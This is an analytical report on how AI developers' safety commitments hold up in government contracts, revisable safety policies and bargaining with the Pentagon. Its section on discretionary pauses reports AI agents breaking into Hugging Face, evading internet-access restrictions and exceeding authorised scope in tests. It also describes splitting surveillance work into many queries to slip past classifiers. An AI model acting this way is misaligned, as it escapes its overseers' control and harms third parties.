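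The government's main defence in such cases is the sovereign acts doctrine, under which the government as a contractor isn't liable for the effects of its "public and general" acts. In *Conner Bros. v. Geren* (2008), the Army kept a builder off a base for several weeks after the attacks of September 2001. A federal appeals court rejected the builder's claim for the cost of the delay because the Army had acted for military reasons unrelated to the contract.

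The defence failed in *Winstar*, in Souter's view partly because Congress had aimed much of the 1989 act at the government's own contracts. A general revision of the weapons directive would look more like a public act than would a revision designed to release the Pentagon from one contract. But the defence mainly applies when a public act prevents the government from keeping a promise. A rule that only permits more surveillance doesn't prevent the Pentagon from keeping to a clearly written limit, so the defence should be fairly weak against such a limit.

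OpenAI would find it harder to prove a loss than the banks in *Winstar* did. Those banks had lost large sums, and one, Glendale, recovered about $381 million 15 years after the law changed. If the Pentagon used OpenAI's system for forbidden surveillance, the people under surveillance would suffer most of the harm and OpenAI would still get paid. The Pentagon had also committed only $2 million of the contract's $200 million ceiling by March 2026, according to Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*. *Winstar* could therefore protect OpenAI's investment much better than it could protect the public, unless the contract itself set a payment for a change in the rules.

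### How foreign investors handle changing law

A company that builds an oilfield abroad can't move it if the host government later raises taxes, so it may ask for a stabilisation clause. A freezing clause applies the law at signing to the project for its whole term. An economic-balance clause lets the new law apply but requires the government to restore the company's original financial position. If a new tax costs the company 10 a year, the government might cut its royalty by the same amount or extend the concession.

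Arbitrators have enforced freezing clauses unevenly. In *Texaco v. Libya* (1977), an arbitrator held that Libya had violated such a clause by nationalising two American companies' concessions, and ordered it to honour them. Instead of returning the concessions, Libya settled by supplying crude oil. In *Kuwait v. Aminoil* (1982), a tribunal decided that a similar clause did not prevent Kuwait from nationalising a concession with about 30 years left, as long as it paid compensation. A government with such a clause can often still change its mind, but doing so costs it more.

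Less is known about how economic-balance clauses perform, because they lead first to negotiations, which are usually private. They also add a source of disagreement, because the parties have to work out how much the change in law cost and what would make up for it.

Stabilisation clauses usually protect a company from stricter rules, but OpenAI wants to protect the public from looser ones. An economic-balance clause would therefore need to restore the public's protection rather than the company's profit. For instance, if the Pentagon dropped a requirement for human approval, it might have to accept closer monitoring of how it uses the system.

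Investors also have the advantage of often being able to take a dispute to arbitrators outside the host country, while an American supplier to the Pentagon normally has to use American courts and procedures. Howard and Versweyveld consulted procurement experts who had never seen a freezing clause in a US government contract, so OpenAI would have little precedent to rely on.

### What a supplier can do about a breach

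OpenAI says that "as with any contract" it could terminate the agreement if the government broke the terms. This is doubtful for a standard procurement contract. Tillipman explains that under the Contract Disputes Act, a supplier in a dispute must typically keep working and seek relief later, usually money. The decision may come months or years after the contested use. The Pentagon can end the contract for its own convenience, and it then normally pays for the work done and the cost of stopping, but not for the supplier's lost future profit.

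OpenAI's contract is probably not of this kind. Infobae's *El Pentágono acelera sus compras de IA militar* (2026) reports, from public records, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all hold other transaction agreements with the Pentagon's AI office. The Contract Disputes Act doesn't apply to these, which changes the supplier's position:

| | Standard procurement contract | Other transaction agreement |
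|---|---|---|
| Must the supplier keep working during a dispute? | Typically yes | Only if the agreement requires it |
| Who decides the dispute? | A Pentagon contracting officer, then an appeals board or a court | Whoever the agreement names, within the limits of federal law |
| Can the supplier leave over a breach? | Rarely | If it negotiated that right |
| What can it recover? | Usually money | Whatever the agreement provides |

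The second column could be better or worse for OpenAI, which may have obtained a right to suspend service at once or may have no effective procedure at all. OpenAI had little time to find out which, since Zvi says negotiations started on a Wednesday and the contract was signed that Friday.

Even with a clear right to leave, a developer may be unable to withdraw a model that the military depends on. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told commanders to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

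### The amendment of 2 March

OpenAI announced new wording three days after signing. The first sentence begins "Consistent with applicable laws" and states that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The second adds that "the Department understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of the same people, including with personal data bought from companies.

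The opening phrase could be a condition or merely a reminder. If it is a condition, the Pentagon has promised only to avoid illegal surveillance, and the limit will loosen whenever the law does. If it is a reminder, the ban applies regardless of existing law. Tillipman leans towards reading it as a condition, because the rest of the published contract also leaves interpretation to the government. But the second sentence covers purchased data, which agencies can already analyse lawfully. That sentence would have almost no effect if the ban covered only illegal surveillance, and courts try to avoid readings that make words pointless. The amendment therefore probably goes beyond existing law.

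The word "intentionally" creates a different gap. Suppose an analyst asks the system to map the contacts of a foreign group, and the result includes detailed profiles of 300 Americans. The Pentagon could say that it never intended to watch them. To close this gap, Tillipman suggests that the contract could define domestic surveillance to include foreseeable side effects, or set a procedure for handling information about Americans that turns up by accident.

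Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, went through other words as a hostile Pentagon lawyer might. Zvi quotes his analysis, which supplies the first four rows here:

| Wording | How a hostile lawyer could use it | How convincing this is |
|---|---|---|
| "Surveillance" | In FISA it means intercepting communications, so analysing purchased records doesn't count | Not very, since the second sentence mentions purchased data |
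| "Tracking" | It needs a particular target over time, so a single search for everyone who visited a mosque doesn't count | Fairly, since the published text has no definition |
| "Monitoring" | It also has to continue over time | Fairly, for the same reason |
| "The Department understands" | This records an opinion and promises nothing | Partly, though "shall not" in the first sentence is a promise |
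| "U.S. persons and nationals" | It leaves out most foreigners who are in the country temporarily | Very, since this is the usual legal meaning |

Carson still thought the language was an improvement if the Pentagon applied it in good faith, because a limit on purchased data is stricter than current law.

The amendment is good evidence that the parties can strengthen a commitment quickly. It followed an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees, a user boycott and a surge in downloads that took Claude to the top of Apple's App Store. The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* also cites leaks about how OpenAI had pursued the deal while Anthropic was still negotiating. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the company had rushed.

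This pressure worked under unusual conditions. Critics could identify the gap on purchased data because OpenAI had published the relevant clauses, and the Pentagon had just cut off the only developer whose model was working on its classified networks. Zvi, relying partly on private sources, reports that in its last talks with Anthropic the Pentagon had refused to give up the right to analyse bulk data on Americans. If so, within days it gave OpenAI much of what it had just refused Anthropic. A later amendment that loosened the wording could stay secret, and nobody outside would know to object.

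OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement, but it didn't publish any contract wording for this. Poulson found that OpenAI already had a separate $3.5 million contract to train staff on an AI platform at US Cyber Command, which has shared its commander with the NSA. That contract may not contradict the announcement, but it shows that excluding specific agencies may cover little.

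### Whether safeguards work better than wording

OpenAI responds to much of this criticism by saying that it relies less on wording than on security-cleared staff and its cloud-only safety stack, whose classifiers it can update. It claims that this makes its limits more enforceable than Anthropic's were, but accounts of Anthropic's arrangement conflict. According to Judge Lin's order, Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts or block a forbidden use. Zvi reports that Claude Gov had classifiers that could refuse or flag requests, that the model itself could also refuse them, and that Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries. If he is right, OpenAI's advantage is smaller than it claims.

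These safeguards work better for some limits than others. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which a cloud-only service doesn't allow. But a model in a data centre could choose targets and send them to a drone while the connection lasts. Zvi reports that Anthropic saw little value in the cloud restriction because it expected such models to run in the cloud anyway. Surveillance is also hard to recognise from individual requests. A classifier might block a request to follow a named American but miss the same work split into hundreds of searches by phone number.

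The cleared staff may notice misuse, but they are also there to help the people they would have to report. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes a contract document dated 27 February that provides for OpenAI engineers to help the military use the system, including in "warfighting support settings".

Tillipman mainly objects that the safeguards conflict with the permission for all lawful purposes. If a classifier blocks a lawful request, the published text doesn't specify whose decision prevails, OpenAI's or the Pentagon's. Hegseth's January strategy memo told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", a phrase that could cover technical constraints. Altman told his staff he hoped the government would work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them", which describes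 a customer's tolerance rather than a right OpenAI holds. He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted.

The wording and the safeguards therefore depend on each other. A classifier that blocked the tracking of Americans through purchased data would have blocked a lawful use before 2 March, but enforced a limit in the contract afterwards. OpenAI says in its explanation of the deal that it has "full discretion" over its safeguards, but the clauses it published don't include this right. The "System Oversight" section of the 27 February document might contain such a right, but the Pentagon redacted the whole section.

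The September ruling against Anthropic adds to the uncertainty, because the D.C. Circuit counted built-in restrictions as part of the supply-chain risk. By the Pentagon's reasoning, OpenAI's arrangement should worry it more, since OpenAI can change its classifiers during an operation, whereas Anthropic couldn't access a deployed copy of Claude. Tech Policy Press asked why similar restrictions with stronger enforcement had become acceptable. The Pentagon may not expect OpenAI to use its safeguards against a lawful military request.

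### What has changed since March

OpenAI's published text showed no further amendment by late July 2026. That month, Warren asked Hegseth whether the contract wording had changed since February and requested the full terms. In November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still described OpenAI's limits by quoting the company's July principles, which repeat the three flat bans.

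It has been hard to establish which text is in force. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document, released after a lawsuit, that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says that the document was an early draft, that it rejected the wording and that the final contract omits it. Neither side has published a complete signed version to confirm this. If the parties often revise an agreement, they need at least a reliable record of its current text.

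Other developers have disclosed less. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for classified networks with eight companies: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. It gave few details beyond permission for "lawful operational use". Fortune (2026) reports that xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted terms similar to OpenAI's.

Google's terms are the best known of the rest, though mainly from a report by The Information. Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that Google confirmed it had amended its contract. The amendment reportedly includes language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. But Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* reports that Google has no veto over how the government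 uses its models and must adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) quotes Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, calling the terms "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

If those reports are right, Google's filters are an evolving commitment that the customer can revise. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every developer, but Google ended up with nearly the opposite arrangement on control of the safeguards, which OpenAI considers the most important point.

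## How have commitments that one side can revise fared?

Google reportedly lets the Pentagon adjust its filters, but usually the side that can revise a safety commitment is the developer that made it. These commitments have a mixed record. Developers have loosened promises about expensive future steps, sometimes shortly before those steps might have been required, and have interpreted inconvenient rules narrowly. They have also paused work when no published promise clearly required it, though usually after something had gone wrong.

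### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps people build biological weapons. Version 2.2 (2025) was "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, contains no such general promise.

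| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model in training needs better security than Anthropic has | Anthropic pauses training until the security is ready | Anthropic must delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Safeguards for much more capable models | Requirements for Anthropic, many still undefined | Recommendations for the whole industry |
| Next threshold for AI that does AI research | Fully automating an entry-level researcher's job | Compressing two years of AI progress into one |
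| Goals for future safety work | No separate list | A public roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments" |
| Who can change the policy | The board, after consulting Anthropic's trust | The same |

Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace its escape clause through the versions. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version onwards, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection.

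The most important change is what happens when Anthropic is unsure about its rivals. Under version 2.2, the strict safeguards applied unless Anthropic invoked the exception. Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to delay a highly capable model only if it has clear evidence that no rival is close, or strong evidence that every rival with such a model is containing the risk. In a close race with one careless competitor, neither condition holds, so the policy requires no delay.

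### The reasons and the objections

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. If it stopped while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) added in its announcement that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't make a strong case that they are safe, but the results don't prove that they are dangerous either. Longer studies have also been inconclusive, partly because more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

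The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to find its models dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions because of it. A closed threshold has this weakness whenever the party that would lose out if it were crossed also does the measuring.

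In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher treats Karnofsky's remark as evidence against letting companies write their own rules. Gallagher also recalls that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

The timing gives this prediction some support. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating a junior researcher's work, but that this was becoming harder to rule out. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk from models with misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one. Anthropic then no longer had to show that the remaining risk was acceptable, though it had not simply avoided the work, since it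 had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came to view it more positively. They doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to one that a company won't follow. However, they think a real pause would have been a credible warning to governments, while a report in which the company admits to high risk will attract much less attention. They also note that Anthropic could easily have added more unconditional promises, such as requiring board approval before deploying models above a certain capability.

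Anthropic's reasons are good grounds for not promising a pause that would bind it regardless of what its rivals do. They are weaker grounds for letting Anthropic alone decide when its rivals' behaviour excuses it from pausing, because it could have asked an outside body to decide.

### Smaller revisions

Some of Anthropic's smaller revisions have tightened its commitments and others have loosened them. In 2024 it reported that it had finished one set of tests three days after its three-month deadline. Its new policy extended the interval to six months because, it said, rushed tests were worse. In May 2025, the month it first applied its security standard to a model, it narrowed the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders. It argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the relevant risks.

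In April 2026, by contrast, Anthropic gave its trust the power to demand an outside review of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July, the company added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even when the policy doesn't require it. But it also narrowed its promise in version 3.0 to give unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. Under version 3.4, at least 200 employees get the unredacted reports and the rest get a lightly redacted copy.

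Nonbinding goals can produce results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal to build an internal system that finds ways around the company's safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme. The company reports finishing in October 2026, almost three months early. However, Anthropic judged its own success, and the goal didn't require it to delay a product.

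### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI revised its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The new version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

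The reasoning, like Anthropic's, is that one company's restraint achieves less once a rival has released something equally dangerous. The objection is that the least careful developer can then lower the standard for everyone. If a rival's safeguards rate 2 on some scale, OpenAI might lower its own from 10 to 3, and the next developer could cite OpenAI's example. OpenAI's conditions should limit this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, also complained that the revision dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned models and that OpenAI left this out of its list of changes.

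A developer can also weaken a rule by interpreting it. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this classification required safeguards against misaligned behaviour under OpenAI's framework. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended those safeguards only for models that can also act autonomously for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to evaluate. Adler and Zvi thought the wording was clear. Nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to settle the question before the release.

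### How well companies kept earlier promises

Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on eight commitments that the Biden administration had obtained from 2023 onwards. They awarded points for what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, but the average was 53 percent. On protecting model parameters from theft, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

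These scores reflect what companies disclose as much as what they do. A company that guarded its models well but published nothing about it would score zero. The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders can't check such promises than that companies broke them.

Some later cases look more like breaches. In August 2025, according to Gallagher, xAI set a rule against deploying any model with a dishonesty rate above 50 percent on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model with a rate of 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. The precise number made the problem easy to see, but nobody had a right to enforce the limit.

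Google had promised new evaluations after any material increase in a model's performance. In February 2026 it released an updated Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project, which tracks companies' safety policies, asked about new evaluations, Google first pointed to the earlier model's evaluations. It later said it had run more, but outsiders couldn't verify this.

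### Government testers, embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Outside testers could make broken promises easier to detect, but their access is also mostly voluntary. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that provided for joint research and gave it access to major new models for testing before and after release. The announcement mentioned no power to block a release. The government revised its side in June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it towards national security and American competitiveness.

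The UK's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' cooperation, and the British government's 2025 memorandum with OpenAI is expressly not legally binding. A developer that withdrew would lose expert testing and political goodwill, but neither institute has announced any way to compel it to continue. The testing can still be useful. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American centre had found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day.

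Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company but for someone else, may learn more than testers who see only a finished model. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to this arrangement, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. Anthropic has at least partly kept its commitment by giving METR's staff access. It is much less clear how far OpenAI had carried out its pledge by early December. Either company could presumably end such access, though making evaluators leave might attract attention.

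The broadest recent commitment is the accord that the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a signatory that ignored it would mainly risk its reputation and the president's displeasure. After two months, it is too early to judge compliance. But Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei already wants more, including mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties.

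### When discretion led to more caution

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work without an order from a court or regulator. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and postponed its largest planned run until 28 August. It paused more work in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. Reuters reports that it also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks that summer.

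Anthropic went further on 30 November, 11 days after its shares began trading. Scripps News reports that it paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks. It also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research future models. Amodei described the training delay as proactive, not a response to a particular danger.

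These decisions are the best evidence for leaving developers some discretion. A contract signed in 2024 would probably not have covered agents that coordinate an attack during a test, and a developer that did only what its contract required might have carried on. The decisions also suggest that developers sometimes resist commercial pressure.

But most of the pauses followed incidents that had already harmed or endangered somebody else. The companies also decide when to resume. OpenAI said it would restart training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, which leaves outsiders with no condition to check. Some of this caution may have been compliance with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards during development for models at its highest risk level. OpenAI couldn't rule out that level for Astra in August.

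Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this sets it back in the near term, but considers even its best practices badly inadequate. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. The pauses are evidence that the leaders of 2026 were willing, but a customer with a ten-year agreement also has to consider whether their successors will be.

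### What penalties add to a pledge

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled two developers racing for a large prize. An unsafe developer works faster than a safe one but risks a disaster that destroys its winnings. Suppose it works 1.5 times as fast, the prize is worth 100 at the safe speed, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Ignoring small costs and income along the way, a developer can expect these gains:

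| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 50 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | 60 | 30 |

Both developers do better if both are safe than if both are unsafe, but each gains by being unsafe whatever the other does. A pledge without a penalty doesn't change these incentives, so a selfish developer would sign it and then break it.

In the model, developers can agree to be safe, and a penalty then slows anyone who cheats. If the penalty cuts a cheater's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, the cheater falls behind a safe rival working at 1. But if the rival has to impose the penalty itself, it may slow down too. It still wins if its speed falls to 0.7, but loses if it has to stop entirely. Han and colleagues found that some cheaters survived when punishment was this inefficient.

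The study mainly compared penalties for breaking a pledge with penalties for all unsafe behaviour, so it did not directly test pledges without penalties. When punishment was inefficient, the option to make a pledge increased safety at intermediate levels of risk. The developers that did best were safe only with a partner that had also signed the pledge, so a developer that refused to sign faced an unsafe rival and got 30 instead of 60. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is somewhat similar, but nobody penalises Anthropic for breaking it.

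The result depends on the strong assumptions that there are only two developers, the race is short, and cheating is always noticed. The model also assumes that a disaster harms no one but the unsafe developer, which loses only its winnings. This biases the model towards risk-taking, and in particular towards its conclusion that developers should be free to decline the pledge when risks are low.

### When a contract incorporates a policy

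A customer can attach a penalty to a voluntary policy by putting the policy into a contract. Suppose that in January 2026 a customer had signed a contract requiring Anthropic to follow its Responsible Scaling Policy. What Anthropic owed after the February revision would depend on the wording:

| Reference in the contract | Text that binds Anthropic from 24 February |
|---|---|
| "Version 2.2, effective May 14, 2025" | The old text, including the pledge to pause |
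| "As amended from time to time" | Version 3.0, then each later version |
| The policy's name only | Open to dispute, though US courts often start with the version that existed at signing |

Even an agreement that cites a dated version of the policy could leave the pledge open to revision. Version 2.2 includes the footnote that lets Anthropic lower its safeguards and a procedure for changing the policy, and Anthropic could argue that the customer accepted both. A customer that wants the pledge to stay closed should therefore also exclude those two passages.

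A contract that binds a developer to whichever version of its safety policy is current gives the customer little protection if the developer can rewrite the policy at any time. In *Harris v. Blockbuster* (2009), a federal court in Texas refused to enforce an arbitration clause, calling it illusory because Blockbuster could change its terms at any time, even for earlier disputes. A developer's promise to follow a policy it can freely change could fail for the same reason, unless the contract requires notice and protects the customer from retroactive changes.

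Notice also matters when the policy binds the customer, as Anthropic's Usage Policy binds schools. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), a telephone company posted new terms on its website without telling a customer. A federal appeals court held that his continued use of the service alone did not bind him to the new terms.

Anthropic's internal review provides a weaker link between its scaling policy and its contracts. The officer responsible for the policy must review major contracts for consistency with it, but this gives suppliers and customers no rights. The 2025 text limited the review to "deployment partnerships", while the 2026 text lists them only as an example, so the review could now cover compute contracts.

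Legislators can also make a policy binding. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers can change the framework if they publish the new version and a justification. Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with the law. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the scaling policy and says it has no binding safeguards. Anthropic says it wants to keep the scaling policy focused on the most serious risks and address legal requirements separately. Whatever its motive, its more detailed promises remained outside the law, which suggests that making a policy enforceable can give a company a reason to promise less in it.

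## How does unequal bargaining power change the answer?

A developer decides how much to promise in its own safety policy, but it has to bargain over this in an agreement with a government or a cloud provider. The side that can more easily do without the deal usually gets better terms. The side whose position is about to weaken has the most reason to close a safety term early, but this helps only if courts will enforce the term and the other side can't retaliate against insisting on it.

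### What a fallback is worth

In the standard bargaining model, which John Nash published in 1950, each side's power depends on its fallback, meaning what it would get without a deal. Suppose a deal between a developer and a government is worth 100 in total. Without it, the developer would get 40 from other customers and the government would get 10 from an inferior supplier. The deal therefore adds 50, and if they split that equally, the developer gets 65 and the government gets 35.

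If d is the developer's fallback and g is the government's, the developer gets

d + (100 − d − g)/2 = 50 + (d − g)/2.

Each point off the developer's fallback costs it half a point in the deal, even though it never uses the fallback.

In theory, unequal bargaining power should affect the price more than the safety terms. Suppose a limit on use is worth 20 to the developer and removing it is worth 12 to the government. Together they are better off by 8 if they keep the limit, so even a weak developer should be able to keep it by accepting less money. This fails when money can't make up for the limit, and the weaker side then has to concede on safety terms. Anthropic's prototype agreement with the Pentagon was small compared with the company's revenue, and officials who want unrestricted use of a model are unlikely to accept a discount instead.

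### A threat that works without being carried out

Now suppose the government can credibly threaten to cut the developer's fallback from 40 to −20, for example by telling its contractors to stop dealing with the developer:

| Situation | Developer's fallback | Government's fallback | Developer gets | Government gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 40 | 10 | 65 | 35 |
| A credible threat | −20 | 10 | 35 | 65 |
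| A threat that would cost the government 20 to carry out | −20 | −10 | 45 | 55 |
| A threat that a court has an even chance of blocking | 10 on average | 10 | 50 | 50 |

The threat gains the government 30. If the developer gives in, the government loses nothing, because it never has to blacklist anyone. A threat helps the government even when carrying it out would hurt both sides, as long as it would hurt the developer more.

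Hegseth made this kind of threat in February 2026. The ban that followed covered the Pentagon's contractors and their partners, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026), so it directly weakened Anthropic's fallback.

A government negotiating with several developers may have reason to carry out such a threat even after talks with one have failed, because doing so can affect its talks with the others. Without that reason, carrying out the threat would usually only hurt the government, so a developer might doubt it. In Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, an unnamed person, apparently an official, acknowledged that the fight was useful for setting the tone of talks with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Another unnamed source said that senior defence officials had "embraced the opportunity to pick a public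 fight", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). If both sources are right, the failed talks hurt the Pentagon less than they appeared to.

Courts can therefore help a developer long before they decide a case, because a threat they will probably block is weaker in negotiations. In the table, an even chance that a court blocks the threat raises the developer's share from 35 to 50. But Anthropic had to defeat designations under two statutes, and *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) notes that the government "only had to win once". If two courts each had an independent, even chance of blocking the threat and the developer needed both, it would escape only a quarter of the time. Its average fallback would be −5, and its share would be 42.5. This calculation overstates Anthropic's problem, because its victory in California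 still blocks the wider ban on dealing with contractors.

The protection is also weak where judges defer to the government. The D.C. Circuit asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour on national security grounds, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation of Supply-Chain* suggests the ruling could also reach other domestic suppliers. If it does, it weakens the fallback position of every developer with similar limits, including those the government never threatens.

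### When a limit is not for sale

The model assumes that enough compensation can make up for losing any term. Suppose instead that the developer counted losing its limits as a loss of 150. A deal without the limits would then be worth −50 to the pair, which is less than the −10 total of their fallbacks under the threat. No division of the deal could leave both at least as well off as their fallbacks, so the developer walks away.

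A deal that kept the limits might be worth 90 and leave both sides much better off than no deal. But the government may be equally unwilling to trade. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that a senior administration official called negotiating individual uses with Anthropic unworkable. If neither side compromises, both lose the whole gain from the deal, and the government has to carry out its threat or make its next one less believable.

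A reputation for refusing to trade can also give a party bargaining power. If the government believes that the developer will never give up its limits, it will see the deal worth 90 as the best it can get. Both sides therefore have a reason to present their positions as fixed and to make any retreat embarrassing. Amodei's public refusal and Hegseth's written policy both had this effect, whatever the motives behind them. Such commitments are risky because if both sides make them, they may end up with no deal.

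### Who becomes harder to replace

The result of each renegotiation depends on the two sides' fallbacks at the time, so a review clause favours whichever side has become harder to replace since signing. Suppose the armed forces build their systems around the developer's model and their fallback drops from 10 to −30. At the next review, the developer can get 85 instead of 65. If the armed forces later approve several other models and their fallback rises to 30, the developer gets only 55.

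A closed term limits these swings. If the talks fail, the existing contract continues, so neither side is left without a deal. A side loses that protection if the other can leave or ignore the contract.

In February 2026 Claude was the only model available on the Pentagon's classified systems, and a senior official admitted to Axios that replacing it would be massively disruptive. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Hegseth ordered Claude phased out. In *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*, McNamee relays reports that the military kept using Claude in that campaign through Maven, a Palantir system that helps select targets.

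Sources disagree about how long this lasted. Emil Michael said in September that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the Maven work had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But people familiar with the Pentagon's use of AI told the BBC that Claude was still in use in late September, including in operations against Iran. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* (MyJoyOnline) reports both their account and the Pentagon's announcement on 5 October that it had stopped using the tools. On either account, the replacement took more than six months.

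The main obstacle was probably the systems built around the model rather than the model itself. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it is "simple to swap out the models", but rebuilding everything around them takes much longer. A developer can therefore remain hard to replace for a while after its rivals have caught up.

Even so, the Pentagon's dependence gave Anthropic little power. A supplier can exploit dependence only if the customer believes the supplier might cut it off, and Anthropic had offered to help with a handover. Hegseth's order allowed six months for one. Without a deal, the Pentagon could therefore keep using Claude for several more months and then switch to another model. Cutting off an army during a war could lead to deaths, so a responsible developer will rarely be able to use this kind of power.

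The Pentagon has since become less dependent on any single supplier. Michael called relying on one model a mistake regardless of the dispute, and told reporters that the "number one idea is to get multiple models". This also weakens the bargaining position of the suppliers that replaced Anthropic. Eight companies are now approved for the Pentagon's classified networks, so it could refuse a request like OpenAI's for stricter surveillance wording much more easily today than in March.

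Developers' reliance on cloud providers may move the other way. Anthropic told investors that demand for advanced AI would be "limited principally by the availability of compute", according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be*. Anthropic's long contracts protect the capacity it has already bought, but a growing developer keeps needing more, and it must bargain for each addition based on the alternatives each side has at the time.

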